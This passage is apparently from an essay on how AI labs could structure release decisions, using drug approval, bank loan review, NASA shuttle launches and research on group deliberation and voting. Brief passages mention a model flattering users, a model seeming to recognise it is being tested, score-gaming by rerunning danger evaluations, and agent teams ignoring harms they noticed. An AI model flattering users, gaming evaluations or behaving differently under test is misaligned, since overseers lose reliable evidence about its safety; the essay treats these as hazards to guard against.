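In this example, the usual 2.5% limit is right only if approving a useless drug does three times as much harm as refusing a good one. That ratio could be about right for some diseases, but it can't be right for all. For pancreatic cancer, which usually kills and had no good treatment, Montazerhodjat and Lo put the best limit at 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they found even 2.5% too permissive.

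A regulator can be too cautious about some drugs and too lenient about others. Someone held accountable for delays who pressed for faster approval of every drug would fix the first problem but make the second worse. It would be more useful for them to show which patients lose most by waiting.

The method also requires the regulator to state the harm from each error before seeing the trial's results. A lab could do the same when it sets pass marks for different uses of a model, so that neither advocate could change the stated harms afterwards to suit the result. But Montazerhodjat and Lo mainly weigh the harm from drugs that don't work. Their figures don't justify accepting a 27.9% chance that a drug or a model is deadly.

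### Loans that needed a second approval

The closest match to the danger owner is the risk manager at a bank. At many banks, loan officers earn more when they lend more, while risk managers answer for defaults. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, tested the effect of this arrangement using 76,372 mortgage applications made to a large European bank between February 2008 and September 2011.

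A loan officer at the bank typed in the applicant's details, and a computer rated the application from 1 (best) to 12 and calculated the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The officer could approve a safe application alone. Riskier ones, about 11% of the total, went to a risk manager, who had the final say and usually answered within a day or two.

The risk managers reviewed loans to riskier borrowers, so the raw default rates don't show how much difference they made. Within two years, 3.18% of the loans they approved defaulted, compared with 2.81% of the loans they never saw. To measure their effect, Berg needed to compare nearly identical loans, only some of which had gone to a risk manager.

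Under the bank's rules from May 2009, applications to borrow between 90% and 100% of a home's value needed a second approval if they were rated 6, but not if they were rated 5. The loans rated 6 should have defaulted slightly more often, but 2.54% of them defaulted, compared with 4.36% of those rated 5. Before May 2009, when neither group needed a second approval, the default rate did not drop like this between ratings 5 and 6.

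After allowing for the trend across ratings, Berg estimates that the risk managers reduced the odds of default by 66% at this cut-off. Berg also compared loans that came under the rule in May 2009 with loans that the change did not affect, and found that the odds fell by almost 60%.

Loan officers could get round the rule by changing an applicant's details until the computer gave a better rating. When Berg used the details they had entered first instead of the final ones, the estimated effect fell only slightly, from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9. The problem may be worse where lending relies on such ratings alone, which Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*. Officers there increasingly entered an application several times to get it over the cut-off, and loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default.

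AI labs have similar cut-offs. A model that scores below a danger threshold gets a lighter review, so a product team could rerun a test with slightly different settings until the score was low enough. As with the loans, repeated attempts would be a warning sign if the lab recorded them.

### Why the risk managers helped

The risk managers did not know the borrowers better than the loan officers did. The risk managers all worked in one city, never spoke to applicants, and relied on documents, emails and calls with the officer. In one case Berg describes, the applicants wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed repairs, and neither their income nor their plan covered the cost. The loan officer had seen the same documents but had a reason to overlook the problem.

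Greater experience doesn't seem to explain the result either, since risk managers reduced defaults as much for experienced loan officers as for inexperienced ones. Berg thinks the difference in incentives explains it. In slides for a talk in Chicago, Berg compares the risk manager to the devil's advocate who argued against proposed Catholic saints. The Church rarely rejected a candidate, but people prepared their cases more carefully because they knew someone would argue against them.

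The bank paid risk managers a fixed salary, with no reward for refusing loans, but people at the bank blamed risk management when too many loans went bad. This seems to have been enough to keep the risk managers looking for problems, although in Dewatripont and Tirole's model each advocate needs a reward for winning. A lab may therefore be able to appoint a danger owner without paying a bonus for every hold, if colleagues expect that person to answer for a bad release.

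### The borrowers the bank refused

The effect on lending is much less certain. About 43% of the applications that needed no second approval ended in a loan, compared with 28% of those that did. Berg finds the gap unsurprising, since risk managers reject loans they consider too risky. But this raw comparison lacks the cut-off that makes the estimate for defaults convincing. The applicants sent to risk managers were riskier to begin with, and the figures include people who turned down the bank's offer.

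Berg treats the whole gap as refusals in a rough calculation of whether they were worthwhile. Suppose that 5% of the loans near the cut-off would default if the bank granted them all. The risk managers refuse a third, and the default rate among the rest falls to 2.5%. The refused loans must then have had a default rate of 10%, because two-thirds of 2.5% plus one-third of 10% makes 5%. (Berg's text gives 15%. That would be right if the managers refused a fifth, which fits another of Berg's figures: they accepted about 80% of the applications they saw.)

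On these figures, 85% to 90% of the refused borrowers would have kept up their payments for at least two years. Refusing them all could still make sense for the bank, because it could not tell which of them would repay. The bank expects to recover about 69% of a riskier loan that defaults. If the same holds for the refused loans, losses on them would have been roughly 1.6% to 2.3% a year, more than the bank's margin of about 1%.

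That calculation covers only the bank's money. A family refused a mortgage it could have afforded loses more than the bank loses in margin, unless another bank lends to it. If someone at the bank had answered for needless refusals, they would have had to find out how often this happened.

An unwritten commitment to accept a certain share of applications kept the risk managers from refusing everyone. It was a simple substitute for making someone responsible for needless delay. But such a norm depends on a large, steady flow of cases. If a lab reviews five major models in two years and they all turn out to be dangerous, a commitment to approve four would require it to release four dangerous models.

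Berg studied one bank during and just after a financial crisis, when risky mortgages were unusually likely to fail. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) scored the strength and independence of risk management across US bank holding companies. An earlier version of the study gives the sample as the 74 largest publicly listed ones. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and a smaller risk of extreme losses during it, and their profits and share prices held up better.

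From 1995 to 2010, banks with higher scores had higher returns on their assets in the following period, so strong risk managers don't seem to have reduced profits. But these banks chose how much power to give their risk managers. A bank with careful directors might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid bad loans for other reasons. Unlike Berg's cut-off, this comparison between banks can't rule out that explanation.

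### Challenger and the burden of proof

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53°F. The forecast was about 26°F, and nobody had the data to determine whether the boosters would be safe at that temperature. NASA's managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it over their engineers' objections.

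According to the Online Ethics Center, NASA required the people who thought the flight was risky to prove it, which the engineer Roger Boisjoly had never known it to do. He had been asking since the previous summer for the test data he now needed.

Danger is hardest to prove when people know least. The shuttle had never flown in such cold weather, so the engineers had no data on what would happen. If NASA had instead asked Thiokol to prove that the launch was safe, the same lack of data would have kept the shuttle on the ground. A lab faces the same choice between requiring proof of danger and requiring proof of safety whenever a model can do something that no earlier model could, because its safety team will have no past failures to point to.

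The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident also found that the people with the power to stop the launch did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against it, or that its engineers still opposed it. One manager, Stanley Reinartz, testified that he had decided not to take the matter to the next level. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, had formally restricted launches because of damage to the seals, and then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. Senior managers did not know about the restriction or the waivers. The commission thought the decision-makers would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts.

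Mulloy was poorly placed to be a danger owner because he could both raise and cancel an alarm while being responsible for the boosters' progress. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, the investigation board called for an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and any waivers. NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, which can take objections to the agency's leaders without going through the managers who want to fly.

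### The launch that two officials opposed

In June 2006, NASA held a two-day review to decide whether the shuttle Discovery could fly on July 1. NASA's chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both voted no-go because pieces of foam could break off ridges on the fuel tank, called ice-frost ramps, and damage the shuttle's heat shield. A larger piece of foam from another part of the tank had damaged Columbia's heat shield. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, approved the launch anyway.

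Both officials wrote on the flight certificate that they were no-go but did not object to the launch. Reporters asked repeatedly about the apparent contradiction, and Harwood's *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (2006) gives O'Connor's explanation. O'Connor thought the risk was too high for the shuttle's managers to accept, but that Griffin, the head of the agency, could accept it. A no-go vote normally leads to another review at a higher level. Griffin had attended this review and formally accepted the risk there, so O'Connor saw no point in appealing.

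In a joint statement, O'Connor and Scolese (2006) also distinguished between losing the shuttle and losing its crew. They said that NASA should redesign the ramps first, but that the crew could return safely. If foam damaged the heat shield, the astronauts could wait at the International Space Station for another shuttle. The station could support them for about 82 days, and Atlantis could launch within that time. This safeguard had a weakness, because the fuel tank for Atlantis would have the same ramps.

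NASA's engineers had classified a catastrophe from the ramps as "probable". According to the transcript in SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006), Griffin could not believe that a loss was probable in the next 16 flights, because the shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps without losing a vehicle to them.

Part of this disagreement was about the period that "probable" covered. Harwood explains that the engineers meant over about 100 flights, though NASA planned only about 17 more. If the chance of a loss over 100 flights is one in two, it is about 0.7% per flight and 11% over 17 flights. On that assumption, Griffin was right that a loss was unlikely before the shuttle retired, even though the engineers were right about the longer period. But the 114 safe flights were weak evidence against the engineers, because a 0.7% risk per flight leaves a 45% chance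 of completing that many without a loss.

Griffin also argued that delay would be dangerous. The shuttle had to finish building the space station before it retired in 2010. Waiting for new ramps could leave NASA with six flights to make in the last year, when the pressure to launch would be much greater. He added that the safety chief and the chief engineer "are not paid to worry about schedule risk 4 years in the future".

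A delay owner should make this kind of case. Griffin identified a specific harm from waiting and when it would occur, so others could check his reasoning against the flight schedule. But he also made the decision. Two officials argued to him against flying, but nobody separate from him argued for flying soon, and nobody was in a position to reject his argument for it.

The shuttle's programme manager, Wayne Hale, said that before Columbia people would have kept quiet in the review and then complained in the hallway. Mike Leinbach, the launch director, agreed that staff now spoke more freely. Both were defending a disputed decision at a press conference, but the signed objections support their account. The public learned of those objections within days in 2006, whereas top officials in 1986 had not known that engineers opposed the launch.

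Discovery launched on July 4, two days after thunderstorms stopped an earlier attempt (NASA, 2006), and its crew returned safely. Their safe return is weak evidence of who was right, because one safe flight was very likely on either view.

### The return of Starliner

In June 2024 the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew to the space station on the first crewed test of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and for a time it could not move forward. Four recovered and the capsule docked, but engineers could not work out how many times the thrusters could safely fire on the way home.

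On August 24, NASA decided to return the capsule empty and bring the astronauts home on a SpaceX flight the following year. Ken Bowersox, who ran NASA's space operations, said that all the groups polled had agreed. They included the technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA* (2024). Despite this agreement, Bowersox and the programme's manager, Steve Stich, both called the decision very close, SpaceNews reports. Boeing was willing to bring the crew home on Starliner.

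The Starliner capsule landed safely in September without its crew. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reported that none of the problems during the descent would have prevented the astronauts' safe return. The astronauts stayed in orbit for about nine months instead of roughly eight days, and two others lost their places on the next flight. Someone judging by the result might call the decision not to bring the crew home on Starliner a false refusal.

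The return looked different after NASA published an investigation in February 2026. A thruster on the crew's part of the capsule had failed during the return, leaving only one that could do the same job. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), the investigators wrote that losing that one too would have killed a crew. Astronauts aboard would probably have survived the trip, but with a much smaller margin than intended.

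The investigators were far more critical of how NASA had worked. Some of the 66 people they interviewed about the organisation felt that NASA had to show that the capsule was unsafe, instead of Boeing having to show that it was safe. So the burden of proof was back where it had been in 1986, even though NASA now had independent authorities to prevent this. One person compared arguing the opposing side to "pushing a rock uphill". Stich had denied in 2024 that there were screaming matches, but interviewees said that people had yelled in meetings.

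Starliner's thrusters had also failed on two earlier tests without a crew, and NASA accepted the risk of further problems without finding out whether the thrusters could withstand the heat. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator in 2026, blamed this partly on the agency's wish to have two companies that could carry astronauts. He said in a NASA statement that the agency had let this aim influence engineering decisions.

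A second company would give NASA another way to reach the station if SpaceX's capsule had a fault, and delaying Starliner postponed that protection. In 2006 Griffin argued openly that delay was harmful and left the engineers free to disagree. In the Starliner programme, a similar concern affected how people presented the engineering evidence. Someone responsible for preventing needless delay could have argued for a second company separately, so that nobody needed to make the thrusters look better than they were.

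NASA also handled the schedule badly. Starliner's launch date kept slipping, so for 41 months of the five years before the flight, the planned launch was no more than six months away. Staff were usually preparing to launch soon and rarely had a long, settled period for a difficult repair. A drug reviewer can say no on a fixed decision date, but each time Starliner's launch was postponed, its teams had a new launch date to prepare for.

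NASA also did not formally declare the thruster failures a serious mishap until 2026. Its outside safety panel thought an early declaration would have made clear who had the authority to decide about the crew's return. Isaacman put the damage at about $200 million, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). That figure covers all the test's problems, so it doesn't isolate the cost of NASA's caution in August 2024.

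### What carries over to AI labs

The people and rules in these cases had very different powers.

| Case | Error it guarded against | Power | Effect on that error | Effect on the other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug deadlines | Delay | A date for a decision | Average review fell from 33 to 19 months, partly because of extra staff | More severe problems among last-minute approvals, for uncertain reasons |
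| Bank risk managers | Bad loans | Final say on riskier loans | Defaults fell by more than half | Fewer loans, by an unknown amount |
| Shuttle launch, 2006 | Dangerous flight | No-go vote, written objection, appeal | The administrator heard the objections and accepted the risk | No delay |
| Starliner return, 2024 | Dangerous return | A vote in the review | The crew did not fly on a doubtful capsule | About nine months in orbit for two astronauts |

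The bank gives the best evidence that a danger owner can improve decisions, because Berg could compare thousands of similar cases. Its risk managers had the final say, a power the two-owner proposal would not give a danger owner. The bank could trust them with that power because each loan was small, a refused applicant could try elsewhere, and anyone could notice if they began refusing nearly everything. A lab could safely give a safety reviewer the same power over frequent, minor releases. A single refusal matters much more for a major model, so there the lab has better reason to copy NASA and let someone else decide after hearing the objection.

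In all four cases, researchers and officials knew more about one error than the other. Berg measured the effect on defaults carefully but the effect on lending only roughly. Philipson and colleagues had to convert economic gains into life-years to estimate what patients gained from speed. NASA wrote a report of more than 300 pages on Starliner's problems, and there seems to be no comparable study of a flight it postponed needlessly. A lab that appoints a delay owner should therefore expect to spend money on measuring the effects of delay.

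NASA's written objections would be the easiest thing for a lab to copy. O'Connor and Scolese wrote a few lines above their signatures stating their vote and why they would not block the launch. A delay owner could write a similar note when a lab holds a model back. It would take minutes to write, and the board would know what each owner thought before the outcome was known.

Both NASA decisions were also easier because there was a fallback. In 2006 the crew could shelter at the station, which made flying less dangerous. In 2024 another company's capsule could bring the astronauts home, which reduced the harm from waiting. Labs can prepare both kinds of fallback. If a lab can withdraw a model quickly, a mistaken release does less damage, and if it keeps an older model running well, customers lose less during a hold. But a lab can't recall a model once people have downloaded copies, so it needs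 to get the decision to release such a model right the first time.

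## How should members share information, dissent and vote?

An approval body can hear both owners and still decide badly, because facts known to only one member often don't come up in the meeting. Groups choose better when their members really disagree beforehand, and when they exchange facts before saying which option they favour. Appointing a devil's advocate can also help, though a sincere dissenter seems to help more. In theory, requiring everyone to agree can let through more dangerous releases than a majority vote, although groups in an experiment did not make that mistake.

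### Facts that only one member knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two had four of each. In some groups, every member read everything. In the rest, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. Different members read different good points, so each group still had all the facts among its members.

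When every member had read all the information, 83% of the 18 groups chose candidate A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups in which the information was split among members. Discussion did not correct the mistake. In one version with split information, the share of students who preferred candidate B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it.

Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus attribute the failure partly to how many people can raise each fact. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which in a hidden profile is the wrong one.

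A lab could easily have a hidden profile before a launch. One member has read a transcript in which the model seemed to recognise a test, another knows that a safeguard failed at a partner company, and a third has heard that the monitoring team is short of staff. Each thinks the release is fine apart from one small worry. Reassuring facts can be split among members in the same way, and then the body holds back a safe model.

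Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was split among members, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report the two main correlations in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*. Decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 (where 1 would be a perfect match) with the share of members' unique facts that came out, and 0.25 with the share of the discussion that dealt with those facts. Getting every fact out once seems to matter more than dwelling on it, though correlations can't show that sharing facts caused the better decisions.

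Nicholson and colleagues also list remedies that researchers have tried. Groups exchanged facts better and made better decisions when members were told who knew about what, and also when they had to rank every option. Making the group accountable to an outside audience improved neither. That's a warning for the two-owner proposal, since a person can be accountable for an error and still not know what a colleague has seen.

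Voting without discussion doesn't solve the problem either. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each person knows two facts that suggest guilt and one that suggests innocence, so all three vote guilty, even though together they know three facts that suggest innocence and only two that suggest guilt.

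### Disagreement before the meeting

Stasser and Titus expected groups with split opinions to do better, but the groups they had set up to disagree did no better than the others. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, suggest this is likely because the students' actual preferences matched the planned ones in at most 15 of 57 groups.

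Their own experiment avoided this. Students first read about four applicants for an airline pilot job and privately named their favourite. The researchers then used those answers to form 135 groups of three. One applicant was clearly the best on the full evidence but looked worse than the others on what each student had read.

| Members' favourites before the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose the best pilot |
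|---|---|---|
| All the same, and wrong | 28 | 7% |
| Different, and all wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Different, and one right | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had the full information | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong. Groups that disagreed mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 54% in groups that agreed, and talked for about 26 minutes instead of 15. They therefore said more about the pilot nobody had favoured. In one of the groups that agreed, members named their favourite and stopped without exchanging any facts. A single dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split.

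The second row matters most for an approval body, because a danger owner who is wrong about the specific danger can still start a discussion that uncovers the real one. The testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update were in roughly this position, and a longer discussion might have led someone to notice that the model was flattering users.

The evidence for that row is fairly weak, since it compares 12 successes in 46 groups with 2 in 28. In the third row, the researchers could not randomly assign which students initially favoured the right candidate, so those who did may have been more perceptive to begin with. The researchers also gave all the groups a good reason to keep looking by telling them that one candidate was clearly the best, and nobody can give an approval body that assurance.

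### Devil's advocates and opposing plans

If no member disagrees, the chair can assign someone to disagree. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup argues against a proposed plan without having to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, two subgroups prepare plans that rest on opposite assumptions and then debate them. Researchers usually compare these methods with ordinary consensus, in which members talk until they agree.

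Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan made this comparison in a 1986 laboratory study, *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*. Both methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and the opposing plans led to the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

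Later work mostly agrees about quality. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis as evidence that both methods improve group decisions. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (1989), Schweiger and Sandberg found that groups using either method made better recommendations than their average member had made alone. Findings on satisfaction are less consistent. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) used a business game with final-year students and experienced managers, who were more satisfied with opposing plans than with either of the other methods.

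The methods have also had mixed results with hidden profiles. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, tested a procedure closer to the two-owner proposal, in which each of three members had to argue for one candidate and against the other two. Members brought up more facts, including facts that only one of them knew, but Nicholson and colleagues report that the decisions were no better. Perhaps people who are busy making a case consider new facts mainly for their use in the argument. The two-owner proposal may reduce this problem by giving the decision to someone who isn't making a case, but the experiment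 didn't include such a person.

Members of consensus groups accept decisions more readily, which matters at a lab too, because the people who lost the argument still have to carry out the decision. A lab could have members debate opposing plans for a flagship release and use ordinary discussion for a small update.

### Dissent as a job

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on whether dissent works as well when the dissenter is only playing a part. Each participant discussed a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. In the conditions with dissent, one of the three argued for a high payment while everyone else wanted a low one. Some participants believed that this was the dissenter's real opinion, while others heard the same arguments but knew that the experimenter had asked for them.

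In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) describe an experiment in which they counted and rated the solutions that people produced. A sincere dissenter did better than three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who was known to believe the assigned position. The paper also reports that in an earlier comparison of sincere dissenters and devil's advocates, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that someone who truly believes something different stimulates your own thinking, and that you can't argue with a person who is pretending.

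The danger owner and the delay owner must each argue one side as part of their job, so colleagues could come to treat them as role-players. But unlike a devil's advocate, who can forget the argument after the meeting, each owner will have to answer for a particular kind of error. The bank's risk managers also had an assigned role and still reduced defaults, but they had the final say, so they didn't have to convince anyone.

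An owner who objects to everything gives the decider no information. If the danger owner objects to 90% of dangerous releases and 20% of safe ones, an objection raises the chance that a release is dangerous from 3% to about 12%. If the owner objects to every release, the chance stays at 3%. Both owners therefore need to be free to say that they have no case this time, and their colleagues need to have seen them say it.

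It would also help to appoint people who already worry about the error they will answer for. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups made a series of decisions about how to divide money between two options. They were less likely to stick with a losing course if members had disagreed at the start and one also played devil's advocate. A formal role may work best when it lets someone press a concern they already have.

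### When everyone must agree

After discussion, a body that votes needs a rule for counting the votes. The earlier arithmetic with two reviewers supported requiring every member to approve as protection against a dangerous release, but it assumed that each reviewer votes on their own evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that sensible jurors might not vote that way.

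Their argument also applies to a release decision. Suppose six members vote without talking, half of the models they see are dangerous, and each member's private evidence is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that releasing a dangerous model is as bad as blocking a safe one.

1. A member has worrying evidence and wonders how to vote. Under unanimity, this vote matters only if the other five all vote to release.
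2. If those five are voting on their own evidence, they have five reassuring results against one worrying one. The model is then about 97% likely to be safe, so the member should vote to release.
3. If every worried member reasons this way, the five approvals mean much less than they seemed to.
4. The reasoning settles at a point where members with worrying evidence don't mind which way they vote. With these numbers, they vote to release about 65% of the time.

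| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models held |
|---|---|---|
| Four of six must approve | 7% | 26% |
| All six must approve, and everyone votes on their own evidence | 0.1% | 88% |
| All six must approve, and members vote strategically | 19% | 49% |

With strategic voters, unanimity makes both errors more common than the four-vote rule does. Even with honest voters, it wastes information. In the earlier worked case, four reassuring results and two worrying ones would lower the chance of danger from 3% to about 0.6%, which is below the 1% threshold, so four votes are enough there too.

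Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. Participants had to work out which of two jars they were drawing from, and each saw one ball, which matched the jar 70% of the time. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted against their own evidence, roughly as the theory predicted. In groups of six, people in the worried member's position did this in nearly half of their votes.

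Contrary to the theory, however, the groups made fewer of the errors that correspond to a dangerous release when the rule was unanimity than when it was majority. Small departures from the predicted behaviour make a big difference under unanimity, because a mistaken release requires all six members to approve it. If worried members vote to release 48% of the time instead of 65%, the share of dangerous models released falls from 19% to about 7%, close to the figure for the four-vote rule.

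The theory also assumes that members don't talk before they vote. Members who can ask each other what they know don't have to guess it from the voting rule. When the experimenters allowed a non-binding straw poll before the real vote, most participants revealed their evidence honestly. The practical danger for a lab is that a member with private doubts signs because everyone else has. Having each member write a reason beside their vote makes this harder to do unnoticed.

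### Voting one after another

Votes can also lose information when members cast them in turn. The FDA's advisory panels, groups of outside experts who vote on whether to recommend a drug, used to vote around the table. The agency moved to simultaneous votes from about 2007 because it was concerned that early votes would sway later ones. The economists Newham and Midjord analysed the panels' votes and found evidence that this had happened under the old procedure.

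Herding can be reasonable for each member. Suppose twelve members vote in turn on a drug that has an even chance of being good, and each has evidence that is right 70% of the time. If the first two approve, the third should approve even with worrying evidence, because two reassuring results outweigh one worrying one. The same is true for everyone after that. The panel votes 12–0, but the vote reflects only what the first two knew, and the drug has about an 84% chance of being good. If all twelve had judged it independently and approved, it would almost certainly be good.

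Real panel members hear the same presentations, so their views are never this independent, and some of their agreement comes from good evidence. But voting simultaneously has no downside. At a lab, the first person to speak may be the chief executive, which gives the others a second reason to follow.

### Letting one person say yes

*Catching Outliers* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes venture capital firms where a single partner, called a champion, can approve an early investment that the others oppose. The same firms tend to use majority or unanimous votes for later, larger investments.

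This can make sense under their model because an early investor can lose only the money put in, while a rare success can repay it many times over. The best early ideas often divide opinion, so a firm that needs broad agreement will fund plans that nobody minds and miss the exceptional one. Suppose a $1 million stake has a 3% chance of returning $100 million. Most partners will correctly expect it to fail, yet its expected return is $3 million.

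A public release of a powerful model is nearly the opposite case. Releasing a month earlier brings a limited gain, and the release carries a small chance of enormous harm. If a lab let any one executive approve such a release, it would be copying the rule where it fits worst. The rule fits small trials the lab can reverse, such as giving a new feature to a few hundred users.

It also fits requests for a short test. If only one member sees a reason for a test like the one in the worked case, the company risks little by letting that member order it. The right would need a time limit to keep it from becoming a veto.

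### A safety lead in teams of AI agents

Responsibility can also get lost while a group is working, long before anyone votes. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) studied this in teams of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as file access. A lab shouldn't base a committee's design on their results, which are evidence about agents rather than people.

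In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, but no program could do both. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was 59 points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap varied a lot by task. When agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, teams of the same model did only 3 points worse.

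Srinivasan and colleagues then tried ways to close the gap. A group chat didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, often helped, though the effect varied across models. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager worked most reliably.

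On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, and more likely to treat any harm they noticed as outside their own assignment. These differences accounted for most of the single agent's advantage, which fell from 24 points to 4, averaged across models, once the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found a problem and tried to fix it. The link was weaker for the news recommender.

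The safety score counts only one of the two errors, missed sepsis, so a program could do well on it by treating every patient, at $4,000 each. The experiment had no lead for cost, so it can't show whether a second owner would have restrained the safety lead. All the agents were Claude models, and the safety lead could rewrite the others' work, which is more power than the two-owner proposal gives a danger owner.

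### A procedure for the go/no-go meeting

Taken together, the experiments with people support a meeting in this order:

1. **Private estimates.** Before the meeting, each member writes down the chance that the release is dangerous, the harm from each error, and any fact that others may not know. Nobody sees anyone else's numbers yet.
2. **Facts before preferences.** Members go through the facts and say who knows about what. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40% of groups solved a hidden profile when they exchanged facts first, compared with 7% of groups that began with their preferences.
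3. **The case from each owner.** The danger owner and the delay owner argue their sides, or say that they have no case.
4. **An imagined failure.** Members suppose that the decision they are leaning towards has gone badly and explain why. Nicholson and colleagues found that a similar exercise improved both the exchange of facts and the decision in a hiring task. An approval body should do it for a hold as well as for a release.
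5. **Simultaneous votes with reasons.** Each member writes a new estimate, a vote and a short reason, and everyone reveals them at once. The decider then chooses.

The second estimate is necessary because people stick to their first one. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even if members shared every fact, because members judge new facts by whether they fit their existing preferences. If someone's estimate hasn't changed after an hour of new information, the decider can ask why.

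The decider can use the members' written reasons to see why they still disagree. Two members may give the same chance of danger but vote differently because they disagree about how much harm a delay would do, and another test of the model wouldn't settle that. If instead one member is relying on a test result that the other hasn't seen, the decider can have both read it before choosing.

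## Can opponents agree beforehand on what would change their minds?

Even after a well-run meeting, the danger owner and the delay owner can have very different estimates of the risk. They could then design a test together and write down, before anyone knows the result, how each outcome would change their estimates. Scientists with opposing theories have tried this for decades. They seldom change each other's minds, but they usually define their dispute better and agree on a test. That can be enough to decide on a launch, because the two owners can agree on what to do while still disagreeing about the risk.

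### The steps

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this method adversarial collaboration. It usually goes as follows:

1. Each side states the other's view until the other side accepts the wording.
2. They find a specific point on which they expect different results.
3. They agree on a test and write down what each possible result would mean, including the results they would dislike.
4. An arbiter whom both sides trust records these predictions, settles arguments about the design and keeps control of the data.
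5. They publish the results together, whoever turns out to be right, and add separate comments if they still disagree.

Agreeing on the test beforehand matters because its design can favour one side. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reports that Itay Yaron surveyed more than 400 published experiments on consciousness and found that an experiment's design alone was largely enough to predict which theory it would support. If a lab's safety team and product team each design their own evaluation, each evaluation may likewise favour the view of the team that designed it.

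### An early case

In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman tried to settle an argument about a fictional woman named Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most people in Kahneman's earlier studies thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman believed people were judging how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group.

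Ralph Hertwig thought the word "and" might be confusing people. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites both groups, so "bank tellers and feminists" could mean everyone in either group. Hertwig proposed the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" and predicted that the error would disappear, while Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data.

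Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description. The error appears when the estimate for feminist bank tellers is higher than the estimate for all bank tellers.

| What else students judged | Bank tellers | With "and" | With "and are" | Who was right about "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One other job | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 | Kahneman |
| Nothing (Hertwig's design) | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 | Hertwig |
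| Five other descriptions, ranked first (Kahneman's design) | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 | Kahneman |

Nobody had expected this pattern. Both men concluded that people judge a description differently when they have something to compare it with. Hertwig accepted that confusion over "and" was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that the error could disappear under some conditions. But in their separate comments, Kahneman wrote that the experiments had conclusively rejected Hertwig's explanation, while Hertwig thought it was too early to rule it out.

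Mellers and colleagues advise opponents to accept beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive, and to let each side propose one more. People often notice flaws in a test only when they dislike its result. Limiting each side to one more study lets them act on a good objection without the argument going on forever.

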